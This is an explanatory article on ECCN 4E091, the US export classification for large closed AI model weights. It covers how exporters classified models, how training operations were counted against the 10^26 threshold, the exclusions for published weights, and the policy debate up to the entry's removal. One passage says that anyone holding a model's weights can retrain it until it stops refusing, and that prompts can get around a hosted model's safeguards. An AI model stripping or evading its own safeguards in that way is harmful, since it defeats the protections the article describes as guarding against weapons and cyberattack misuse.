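# ECCN 4E091: the US export classification for AI model weights, from January 2025 to its removal

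## How US export controls work, and why model weights were added

ECCN 4E091 was an entry in US export control law that covered the weights of the largest closed AI models, those trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. The entry was created in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS never enforced the entry. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the entry, and removed it from the regulations on 19 November 2026.

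ECCN 4E091 was one part of a much larger rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It was an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting comments. BIS could issue it without first taking public comments because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of its main powers, exempts its rules from that requirement.

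### From an item to a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Exporters work through the regulations in a set order, which BIS lays out in *Steps for Using the EAR*.

The exporter begins by asking whether the item is subject to the EAR at all. It is not if another federal agency has exclusive control over its export, or, for most software and technology, if it is already publicly available. Other items of US origin are subject to the rules wherever they are. So are some foreign-made items, either because they contain more than a small share of controlled US content or because someone made them with specified US technology or equipment. If the item falls outside the EAR, the exporter has almost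 no duties under them. (Americans still may not support weapons proliferation, even with public information.)

Every item subject to the EAR needs a classification. BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. An item that fits no entry is classified as EAR99. Exporters classify their own items and are liable for mistakes, but they have a right to ask BIS for a ruling, and BIS must give one.

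Whether the exporter needs a license then depends on the ECCN, the destination, the end user and the end use. BIS adds a fifth factor, conduct such as financing or arranging freight for a weapons project. The ECCN and the destination are considered together. The end user or the end use can trigger a license requirement separately, even for an EAR99 item, which has no ECCN of its own. AI models can therefore still need a license now that 4E091 is gone.

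The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* uses an invented case to show how an item's ECCN and destination determine whether it needs a license. An exporter wants to send goods worth $10,000 to Chad. The entry for those goods lists two reasons for control, national security and anti-terrorism, and each reason corresponds to a column in a table of countries called the Country Chart. Chad has an X in the national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a license unless a license exception applies. A license exception is a standing permission to export without an individual license if stated conditions are met. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit for these goods, so this shipment doesn't qualify. The entry also allows for a second exception, so the exporter would check its conditions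 next and apply for a license if the shipment didn't meet them.

With software and data, the first question is what counts as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes BIS's traditional position. Transferring code out of the country is an export, and so is offering it for download abroad. Letting foreigners use software that stays on a US server is not, provided they cannot download it and receive no code, license key or controlled technology. BIS took a similar view of rented computing power in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014. Under this position, a developer does not export a model by letting someone in Paris question a chatbot that runs in Virginia, but does export it by copying the weights to a data center near Paris.

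### Reading the code

The first two characters of an ECCN identify its category and group on the Commerce Control List. BIS divides the list into ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and each category into the same five groups: equipment (A), test and production gear (B), materials (C), software (D) and technology (E). Category 4 is computers, so 4E091 was an entry for computer technology. BIS classified weights as technology even though it described AI models as software programs in the same rule. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export (a "deemed export"). For 4E091, though, BIS waived the license requirement for such releases to employees of companies headquartered in the United States or in certain low-risk countries, so an American developer generally needed no license to let its own foreign staff work with the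 weights.

The last three digits are a less reliable guide. BIS associates numbers from 000 to 099 with national security controls, but the reasons it gave for controlling 4E091 were regional stability, for every destination, and anti-terrorism, for Iran, Syria and North Korea, so an exporter has to read the entry itself. Because the regional stability control applied worldwide, exports to every destination required a license unless an exception applied. The destination affected whether an exception was available and how favorably BIS would review a license application.

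### The dangers BIS had in mind

BIS took its list of dangers from the February 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to BIS's summary, the office said that AI models could enable advanced military and intelligence applications, make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations, and help with human rights violations such as mass surveillance.

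The order of the items probably matters less than the attention BIS gave each one. The text suggests that cyber operations were a real concern for BIS but not the main reason for the rule. BIS gave a worked example for mass-casualty weapons, in which a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences supplies a novice with protocols and troubleshooting. It also cited a second source on these weapons, a Department of Homeland Security report from April 2024. Cyber operations got one clause in that opening passage, though BIS later named cyber weapons among the tasks that developers' safeguards are meant to block. When BIS justified its reach over models made abroad, it said that malicious actors with direct access to weights could get step-by-step instructions for chemical or biological weapons, or develop AI agents capable of advanced cyberattacks.

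BIS used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability when setting which models 4E091 could cover. The entry contained no test of a model's skill in cyber operations or with pathogens. BIS said it would consider better measures of capability as they became available.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had this concern when it removed 4E091. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that removed it, deals with access to computing power and lists cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption alongside weapons of mass destruction among adversaries' possible uses of advanced models.

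### Why the weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the architecture, and write it as code. The program produces close to nonsense until the developer trains it by feeding large quantities of data through it. An algorithm scores the results and, after each round, slightly adjusts the weights, which are the numbers that determine how heavily each intermediate result counts. BIS also calls them parameters, and for 4E091 it defined the term to include any value that the model learns during training. Training produces a very large file of numbers, which together with some supporting code is the model.

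BIS argued that the weights are the part of a model to protect because the other parts are either easy to get or useless without them. Architectures and supporting code are often public, and when they are not, a competent team may be able to reverse engineer them more easily than it could train a model. Without the weights, the architecture and code produce only meaningless output.

A country of concern would also struggle to train such a model itself. BIS said that training an advanced model requires vast quantities of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. The case for controlling weights depends on this difficulty, because withholding an American model would achieve little if the country could easily train an equally good one. The control on weights could therefore only be as effective as the control on chips. BIS partly acknowledged this limit. It left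 smaller models uncontrolled because their weights were already in many countries and foreign developers offered similar models, and it expected foreign models to keep improving. For the most advanced models, it hoped mainly to gain enough time to understand each generation's risks and develop mitigations before the weights spread.

BIS also observed that a model's safeguards are easier to remove for someone who holds the weights. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and put filters around them, but a person who has the file can run the model without the filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. A customer who uses an application programming interface (API) to send requests to a model on the developer's own servers can do neither. BIS placed no new restrictions on API access and presented this as a strength of the design, because people all over the world could keep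 using the best American models while the files stayed in secure places. The design's weakness is that it does nothing about a user who uses prompts to get around a hosted model's safeguards, since that user needs no weights and, on BIS's traditional view, there is no export to license.

BIS made the control strict mainly because anyone can store, copy and send model weights with basic computer technology. It reasoned that malicious actors who took a set of weights could immediately send it anywhere in the world, and that after even one diversion it would be difficult to stop the file from spreading further. Its example was a terrorist organization that obtains an advanced model's weights and potentially keeps all of the model's abilities permanently. A smuggled chip, by contrast, can't be copied this way and eventually wears out. Given the ease of copying and the harm that a single diversion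 could do, BIS concluded that license applications should generally face a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a license unless the applicant shows good reason to grant it.

The same logic applies even more strongly to weights that a developer releases on purpose. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. BIS nevertheless exempted published weights because it judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks.

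As evidence of chip diversion, BIS could cite credible press and other open reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted hardware. It cited no case of diverted weights, but argued that the risk must be greater because files are so much easier to move, which seems a reasonable inference. Theft is a harder problem, because thieves do not apply for licenses. A license requirement affects theft only indirectly, by limiting how many foreign sites hold a copy and by letting BIS demand good security at those sites. It does not protect a developer's servers inside the United States, where the most valuable copies are likely to be.

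BIS held that any export of an advanced model adds some risk of theft, even when the recipient is a vetted company in an allied country with strong export controls. It also accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. So the typical exporter under 4E091 would have been an American AI company moving its own model into a foreign data center, and most disputes would have been about physical security, staff vetting and network security.

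### The chip controls in the same rule

The AI Diffusion Rule also required a license to send advanced AI chips to any destination in the world. For most companies, this was the part with immediate effect, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Companies based in the partner destinations (the United States and 18 other places that BIS treated as low-risk) could generally get chips for use there under a license exception. BIS kept its existing strict rules for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Every other country got an allowance for 2025 to 2027, which Perkins Coie put at roughly 50,000 high-end chips, and could double it by giving the US government certain security assurances. Small orders had their own exception, and data center operators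 that passed a BIS vetting process could obtain far more chips. BIS aimed to keep the clusters capable of training the most advanced models in places where it thought diversion or misuse was unlikely.

The main dates in the entry's history are these:

- January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which creates 4E091, and gives exporters until 15 May to start complying.
- May 2025: Commerce announces on the 12th that it is rescinding the rule, but the text stays in the Code of Federal Regulations, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, later recorded.
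- June 2026: Commerce uses letters to impose a license requirement on two models from the AI company Anthropic, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
- November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the rule with effect from the 19th, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed.

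## Counting training operations against the 10^26 threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed everything 4E091 controlled in the entry's heading, which read "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Three technical notes under the heading defined "parameters" and "operations" and explained how to count the operations. The threshold applied to the amount of training, whatever the size of the model, so even a small model could reach it if trained for long enough.

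In the preamble, the explanation that precedes a rule's text, BIS mostly described the threshold as "more than" 10^26 operations, but in one place it wrote "10^26 or more". The law firm Perkins Coie used "more than", and Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) used both. The entry's text binds exporters, so 4E091 covered a model trained with exactly 10^26 operations. The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody can count training operations that precisely.

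### Where the figure came from

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform close to 10^15 operations per second in a number format that developers commonly use for training. At 40 percent of that speed, about 29,000 H100s would need 100 days to perform 10^26 operations.

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order required the Commerce Department to make developers report on their most powerful models. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

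The order's section on cyberattacks uses the same number. Biden wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The order provisionally counted a model as capable of this if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster above a certain size. BIS adopted neither the cluster condition nor the order's lower figure for biological models in 4E091. 4E091 was also much stricter, because it required a license rather than only a report.

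The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. BIS had published the AI Diffusion Rule five days earlier. The entry survived the rescission because BIS had issued it under export control law.

BIS said it set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were widely available abroad. It also said that government experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The threshold was therefore roughly at the frontier in early 2025.

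The operation count had a practical advantage as a proxy for capability. Developers set a "compute budget" before training, so an exporter would usually know well in advance whether a model was likely to exceed the threshold.

The European Union uses a lower figure. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training exceeds 10^25 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues recommended raising this to 10^26 because they thought the lower figure would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

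### What the two terms cover

The definition of parameters in technical note 1 covers weights and biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its results. The definition excludes settings that engineers choose by hand, such as the number of layers, because the model doesn't learn them.

Technical note 2 defines operations as the mathematical operations used in pre-training and any later training. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Later training includes fine-tuning, which adjusts the model with a smaller, more specialized dataset. The count is cumulative, so a model could finish pre-training below 10^26 operations and exceed the threshold months later through fine-tuning.

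BIS excluded collecting and curating training data from the count, so downloading web pages and removing duplicates don't add to it. Running an AI model to filter out poor text is presumably excluded too, although note 2 doesn't mention that case.

Note 2 doesn't mention abandoned experiments either, though developers run many of them before and during a large project. Erben and colleagues recommend not counting them under the EU's rules. The wording of 4E091 supports the same approach, because a run that contributed nothing to the final weights did not train the model that the exporter wants to send.

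The operation count does not depend on the number format. Developers often save time by using formats with fewer digits, which chips process faster, but note 2 covers mathematical operations without distinguishing between formats.

### Deriving the 6ND formula

BIS gave a worked example in note 2 for a model with a single densely connected layer, in which every input connects to every output. The layer has I inputs, O outputs and no biases. Each connection has one weight, so the model has N = I × O parameters.

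In the forward pass, the model turns an input into an output by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the result to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, or 2N operations for a model with N weights.

In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to change the weights. For each weight it makes two calculations: how much the weight contributed to the error, and how much of the error to pass back to the previous layer. Each calculation again takes a multiplication and an addition, which makes 4N operations. (A model with only one layer has no previous layer and could skip the second calculation, but the figure is about right for real models, which have many layers.)

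The total for each data point is therefore:

2N (forward) + 4N (backward) = 6N

Training a model with N weights on D data points takes 6ND operations. For example, a model with three inputs and two outputs has 6 weights. For each data point, the forward pass takes 12 operations and the backward pass takes 24, so training on 1,000 data points takes 36,000 operations.

In a language model, a data point is a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. D is the number of tokens that the model processes, so a second pass over the same text counts again. Suppose that a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 15 trillion tokens:

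6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

This model is below the 10^26 threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, and training it on 17 trillion would take 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

### How far to trust the formula

The formula is an approximation that leaves out some of the operations in the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others in the same text and needs more operations as the text gets longer. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 operations with the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6 percent.

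An error of that size would matter only close to the threshold. If the trillion-parameter model were trained on 16 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and adding 6 percent would raise that to about 1.02 × 10^26. Under Note 2, exporters were to include all relevant layers, so a developer this close to the threshold should have done the detailed count.

Developers can also estimate the total from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the training time. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. A difference that large could put the model trained on 15 trillion tokens on either side of the threshold, and BIS specified no margin of error.

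The wording of note 2 favors counting from the model's design. BIS wanted the operations needed for every step of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". This affects whether to count the repeated work in activation checkpointing, a common way of saving memory in which the chips discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them later. The repeated work amounts to an extra forward pass, so the total rises from 6N to about 8N operations per token. *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* (2021) includes the extra pass in its totals. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, including it would raise the count from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. An exporter had a good argument for leaving it out, since checkpointing is an implementation choice that the model doesn't require, but BIS never addressed the point directly.

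### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models don't use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a small component sends each token to only a few of them. The example in note 2 is a dense layer, which uses every weight on every token, and BIS gave no instructions for counting operations in mixture-of-experts layers.

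The general definition covers the operations required for training, and an expert that receives no token performs none. This suggests that N should be the number of parameters active for each token, as Erben and colleagues also recommend.

If a model has a trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion on each token, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure for a dense model of the same size. It would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

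*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts* describes a design in which each token goes to two experts in every other layer. This design uses at most a third more operations than the equivalent dense model, however many experts are available. A developer could therefore make a model many times larger by adding experts without bringing its training operations any closer to 10^26.

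### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a grader scores its answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method heavily to improve reasoning. The adjustments are clearly "subsequent training" under note 2. It is less clear whether the operations used to generate the answers also count.

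The operations used to generate answers during reinforcement learning probably count toward the threshold, because note 2 covers all steps in the training process and reinforcement learning requires the answers. An exporter could argue instead that the answers are generated data, which BIS dealt with separately in note 3 and which counts only above a ten percent limit. Erben and colleagues favor counting these operations under the EU's rules, because the answers depend on the current state of the model and have little value for training a different one.

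Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training would have missed more than 99 percent of the operations.

For language models, the cost per token depends on the method:

- *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses 8N, made up of 2N to generate a token and 6N to train on it.
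- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also includes a forward pass through a reference model, a second model whose outputs serve as a comparison. That brings the total to 10N if the two models are the same size.
- *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives 8N for a method called GRPO and 14N for another called PPO, which also trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. Its 8N includes the reference model but no separate pass for generating the answer.

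These figures assume that the developer trains on everything the model writes. The model often has to try a hard problem many times before it produces an answer worth keeping. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the operations used for generation by the number of attempts.

The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example used 9 × 10^25 operations in pre-training. Its developer might then train it on 250 billion tokens of correct answers, each of which took the model 20 attempts of similar length. The training would add 1.5 × 10^24 operations, and writing the attempts would add 10^25. The total would be 1.015 × 10^26 with the attempts and 9.15 × 10^25 without them, so the model's classification depends on whether the attempts count, which BIS left open.

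The amounts in this example are plausible. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the computation for its R1 model on training after the pre-training stage.

### Training data from other models

Technical note 3 covers synthetic data, meaning data that an AI model generated. Without the note, a developer could have trained a very large model, used it to write high-quality training text, and then trained a smaller model on that text. The smaller model might have gained much of the larger one's ability while staying well below 10^26 operations. BIS probably wrote the note to close this gap.

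If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter had to add the operations the other model used to generate that data to the total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it as well. "Published" here means available to the public without restrictions on further distribution.

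Suppose that a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes 4 × 10^25 operations. Two trillion of those tokens, or 12 percent, came from an unpublished model with a trillion parameters, and the company has not published them. Training the larger model took 8 × 10^25 operations. Writing the data took 2N operations for each token, or 4 × 10^24 in all. The smaller model's count is then:

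4 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 + 0.4 × 10^25 = 1.24 × 10^26

The smaller model is over the line, although neither model reached 10^26 through its own training. Small changes to the facts would alter the outcome:

| Facts | What the exporter adds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | Training the larger model and writing the data | 1.24 × 10^26 |
| The larger model's weights are public | Writing the data | 4.4 × 10^25 |
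| The synthetic data is public | Nothing | 4 × 10^25 |
| The data accounts for 9 percent of operations | Nothing | 4 × 10^25 |

The last row shows how easily a developer could have avoided the rule by keeping the share of synthetic data just under the limit. BIS blocked one obvious way of doing this by treating different versions of a model as the same model, so a developer could not stay under the limit by taking 6 percent of the data from one version and 6 percent from the next.

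If several unrelated, unpublished models supplied data for more than ten percent of the operations, the exporter had to count the training of only one, the model that took the most operations to train. But BIS didn't make clear whether each model had to pass ten percent separately. If three models each supplied data for 6 percent of the operations, the opening sentence of note 3 suggests that the exporter could leave out the training of all three, because no single model passed ten percent. The later sentence about multiple models suggests that the exporter had to count the training of the one that took the most operations, because together they supplied data for 18 percent.

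BIS also ruled out counting any operation twice. In its example, model A helps to train models B and C, and both of those help to train model D. The exporter adds A's operations to D's total only once. This seems to mean that the count carried over from one generation of models to the next. If A took 5 × 10^25 operations, B took 2 × 10^25 and D took 4 × 10^25, then D's total would be at least 1.1 × 10^26, even if A produced none of D's data directly. (This assumes that all the weights and data are unpublished and that each share is above ten percent.)

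The EU faced the same problem. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission included synthetic data generation in a model's training computation, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. A developer must also count the original model's computation when it distills that model (trains a smaller one to imitate it) or quantizes it (stores its weights with fewer digits), according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under 4E091, note 3 would have covered many distilled models. A quantized copy would most likely have fallen under the heading itself, because its weights still came from the original training.

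Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the EU's count. They compared it to human-written text, which any developer can reuse for another model. They also warned that it is difficult to tell whether a data set contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it.

A related problem with Note 3 was that a company that bought synthetic data, or generated it through another developer's API, might know which model produced it but not how many operations went into training that model. Developers often keep that figure secret. Asking BIS for a ruling would not have solved this, because BIS would have needed the same figure.

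## Testing whether published weights take a model out of the entry

4E091 had three exclusions for models trained with 10^26 or more operations, and all of them depended on someone having published a model's weights. The entry did not cover published weights. It also did not cover a closed model if the developer had built it on published weights and added only a limited amount of training, or if it took fewer operations to train than a developer would need to match the best published model.

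The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put these exclusions in two notes at the end of the entry. It numbered them separately from the technical notes on counting, so Note 1 and Note 2 are different from technical notes 1 and 2.

### Published weights

As the National Law Review pointed out, technology that is "published" under section 734.7 of the EAR, and so free for anyone to redistribute, is not subject to the regulations. The first sentence of Note 1 therefore only confirmed for weights what was already true of other technology. The other two exclusions took a closed model out of 4E091 but left it subject to the EAR, so the exporter still had to check the end user and the end use.

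Weights can be free to download without counting as published. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) advised that many open-weight models would qualify as published, "depending on the terms of their license". A developer that gives weights only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass copies on has not published them. Weights are harder to classify when the license lets anyone redistribute them but bans some uses, such as surveillance. They probably count as published, because the definition concerns distribution, not use.

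### Closed models built on published ones

The count of training operations includes work by earlier developers. A company might download a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, spend another 2 × 10^25 adapting it, and keep the result private. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the private version falls under the entry's heading even though the company did less than a fifth of the training.

BIS did not want to discourage this kind of work. Under Note 1, a model derived from published weights stayed out of the entry unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a figure set under Note 2, whichever was higher.

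BIS gave the first limit as 2 × 10^25 operations in the preamble, but the entry itself sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. The entry's text governs because the preamble only explains the regulations, so a company that added 2.2 × 10^25 operations was within the limit. The entry's number also makes more sense because it is a quarter of the 10^26 threshold. WilmerHale reported limits of 10^25 operations and 10 percent, which match neither text and are stricter than the law required.

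The percentage is also ambiguous. BIS defined it as a share of the training operations "defined in Note 2", which could mean Note 2 or technical note 2. It probably means Note 2, which describes a specific number of operations. The National Law Review's account also tied the percentage to the most advanced open-weight model. Technical note 2 defines operations, but only to explain what to count. If BIS meant that note, the limit would be a quarter of the model's own training operations.

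### The moving exclusion

The number in Note 2 depended on how capable published models were. To find it, someone would have to identify the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that estimate was outside the entry, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

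The figure could be lower than the number of operations that went into the published model. If a published method could have produced an equally good model with half the operations, the figure is the lower number.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* observed that the exclusion let the scale "float upwards" as open models improved. BIS added that the number of operations setting this scale "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", because better algorithms reduce the operations needed for any given level of capability. Otherwise a company could have exported a closed model without a license in March but needed one in September, only because someone else had published a better training method.

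BIS's reasoning was that nobody has an incentive to divert the weights of a closed model when a better one is free to download. It also wanted to reduce the cost of the rule for closed developers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the exclusion as BIS did in the preamble, as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. That was the aim, but the test in Note 2 compares numbers of operations, and it can go wrong in both directions:

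- Suppose the figure is 2 × 10^26. A developer with secret, more efficient methods uses 1.9 × 10^26 operations to train a closed model far better than any open one. The model drops out of the entry, although it is just the kind of model BIS wanted to control. BIS knew that such methods existed, because it cited "proprietary algorithmic advances" as one reason closed models were ahead.
- Another developer wastes much of its computing power and spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a closed model that is worse than the best open one. This model stays controlled, although nobody would bother to steal it.

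Because the figure cannot be lowered, the first problem gets worse over time as closed developers get more capability from each operation.

### Two cases

In the first case, the Note 2 figure is 4 × 10^25, about the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A quarter of that is 10^25. The fixed limit of 2.5 × 10^25 is higher, so it governs derived models. Note 2 has no effect, because closed models below 4 × 10^25 are already under the 10^26 threshold.

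The limit on derived models would rarely have mattered either. A company that added 3 × 10^25 operations of training to Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded the limit, but the total, about 7 × 10^25, would still have been too low for the entry. Note 1 could have made a difference only for a published model that had taken more than about 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

If a much better open model appeared and the figure rose to 2 × 10^26, a quarter of that, 5 × 10^25, would replace the fixed limit. The entry would also no longer cover closed models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^26 operations, including the model in the synthetic data example, whose total was 1.24 × 10^26.

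Either exclusion is enough on its own. If a company adds 4 × 10^25 operations of training to a published model trained with 1.8 × 10^26, the total is 2.2 × 10^26. That is too high for Note 2, but the added training is within the limit in Note 1, so the entry does not cover the model.

| Note 2 figure | Additional training allowed on published weights | Closed models that leave the entry |
|---|---|---|
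| 4 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | None |
| 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 | None |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | Those below 2 × 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Those below 4 × 10^26 |

Both exclusions therefore start to expand at the same point, when the Note 2 figure passes 10^26.

### Who set the figure

BIS did not give a figure or name the benchmarks in the entry. An exporter could classify its own model under Note 2, but only by relying on guidance from BIS or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Or it could send BIS a classification request, which ArentFox Schiff suggested for anyone who found the idea of self-classification daunting.

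It is unclear whether any such guidance or opinion ever appeared. BIS wrote that exporters could rely on opinions "should such opinions have been published", which allowed for there being none. The agencies had little reason to produce any after Commerce announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025.

Without a published figure, an exporter could use Note 2 only through a classification request. But the limit for a derived model was the higher of two numbers, so a company with such a model could always rely on 2.5 × 10^25 without knowing the other number.

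### Why BIS left open weights alone

BIS thought open weights most helped people who could not negotiate access to a closed model, such as small research groups working on model safety and defenses against cyberattacks, and small companies with expertise that the leading AI developers lack. For example, it said small firms had built many of the best translation applications on open-weight models. It added that governments and independent researchers could examine open models for dangers and develop mitigations. BIS said a closed model's weights are available only to the developer, those who deal with it directly, and anyone who steals them.

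Much of this followed *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department. NTIA considered three approaches: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time".

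The advice was tentative. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited the recommendation to "currently available systems". The report left room for later restrictions, and NTIA acknowledged that the report offered relatively little insight into future releases. NTIA also said that the government could not yet monitor and respond effectively to many of the risks. So the policy was to wait for warning signs that the government still had to build the capacity to detect. BIS kept the same reservation in the AI Diffusion Rule, where it promised to watch for heightened risks and consider what action they might require.

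The Trump administration dropped the reservation. Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Export, Not Ban, Open-Weight AI Models* (2025) reported that White House official Michael Kratsios opposed export controls on open-weight models and wanted America to offer the best ones for export.

### Escaping the control by publishing

Because 4E091 exempted published weights, an American company could have needed a license to send a model to a single secure data center in Brazil, but not to post the same file online, where anyone could download it, including the Chinese military. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption left the controls covering only a narrow class of models, because the government cannot effectively restrict the spread of capabilities after a public release.

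Most closed developers had little reason to publish their weights to avoid a license application, because they earn money from models that competitors cannot copy. BIS was in effect relying on commercial self-interest to keep the most advanced weights private. That works less well for companies that gain from publishing. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model, and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that this could spread K3 far beyond the company's own computing infrastructure and help it compete with closed American systems.

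A developer could also have published part of its work and kept the best of it:

- It could publish a model straight after pre-training and do the later training in private. The final model would be a derived model, and the entry would not cover it if the later training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations. That is enough for a lot of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.
- It could publish last year's model to push up the Note 2 figure. If matching the old model took 3 × 10^26 operations by published methods, a better closed model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 would leave the entry, and so would any rival's model below the figure.

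BIS could have closed these gaps by requiring a license for publication. Section 734.7 already keeps some encryption software and certain files used to make guns subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online. BIS's own reason for exempting open weights, that the benefits outweighed the risks, bears on whether to require a license before publication. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* attributes the exemption to the impossibility of containing weights after publication. That explains why a license requirement would be useless afterwards, but it is no reason not to require one beforehand.

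The case against licensing publication is still substantial. The law and policy site Just Security argued that developers of open models would have to identify their users, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, and that the Center for Data Innovation compared the controls with the encryption controls that the Clinton administration loosened in 1996. There is also a constitutional problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

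### Open models in late 2026

In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones.

The best open models were still slightly behind the best closed models in late 2026. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models were Chinese, including Kimi K3, GLM 5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Hedlin cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Scientific American reports that in Moonshot's own benchmarks, Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but lost to Claude Fable 5.

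BIS had hoped that controlling closed weights would allow time to understand each generation of models. If the lag stays at four to seven months, a perfect control could delay cyber misuse by roughly that long, after which anyone could download a comparable model.

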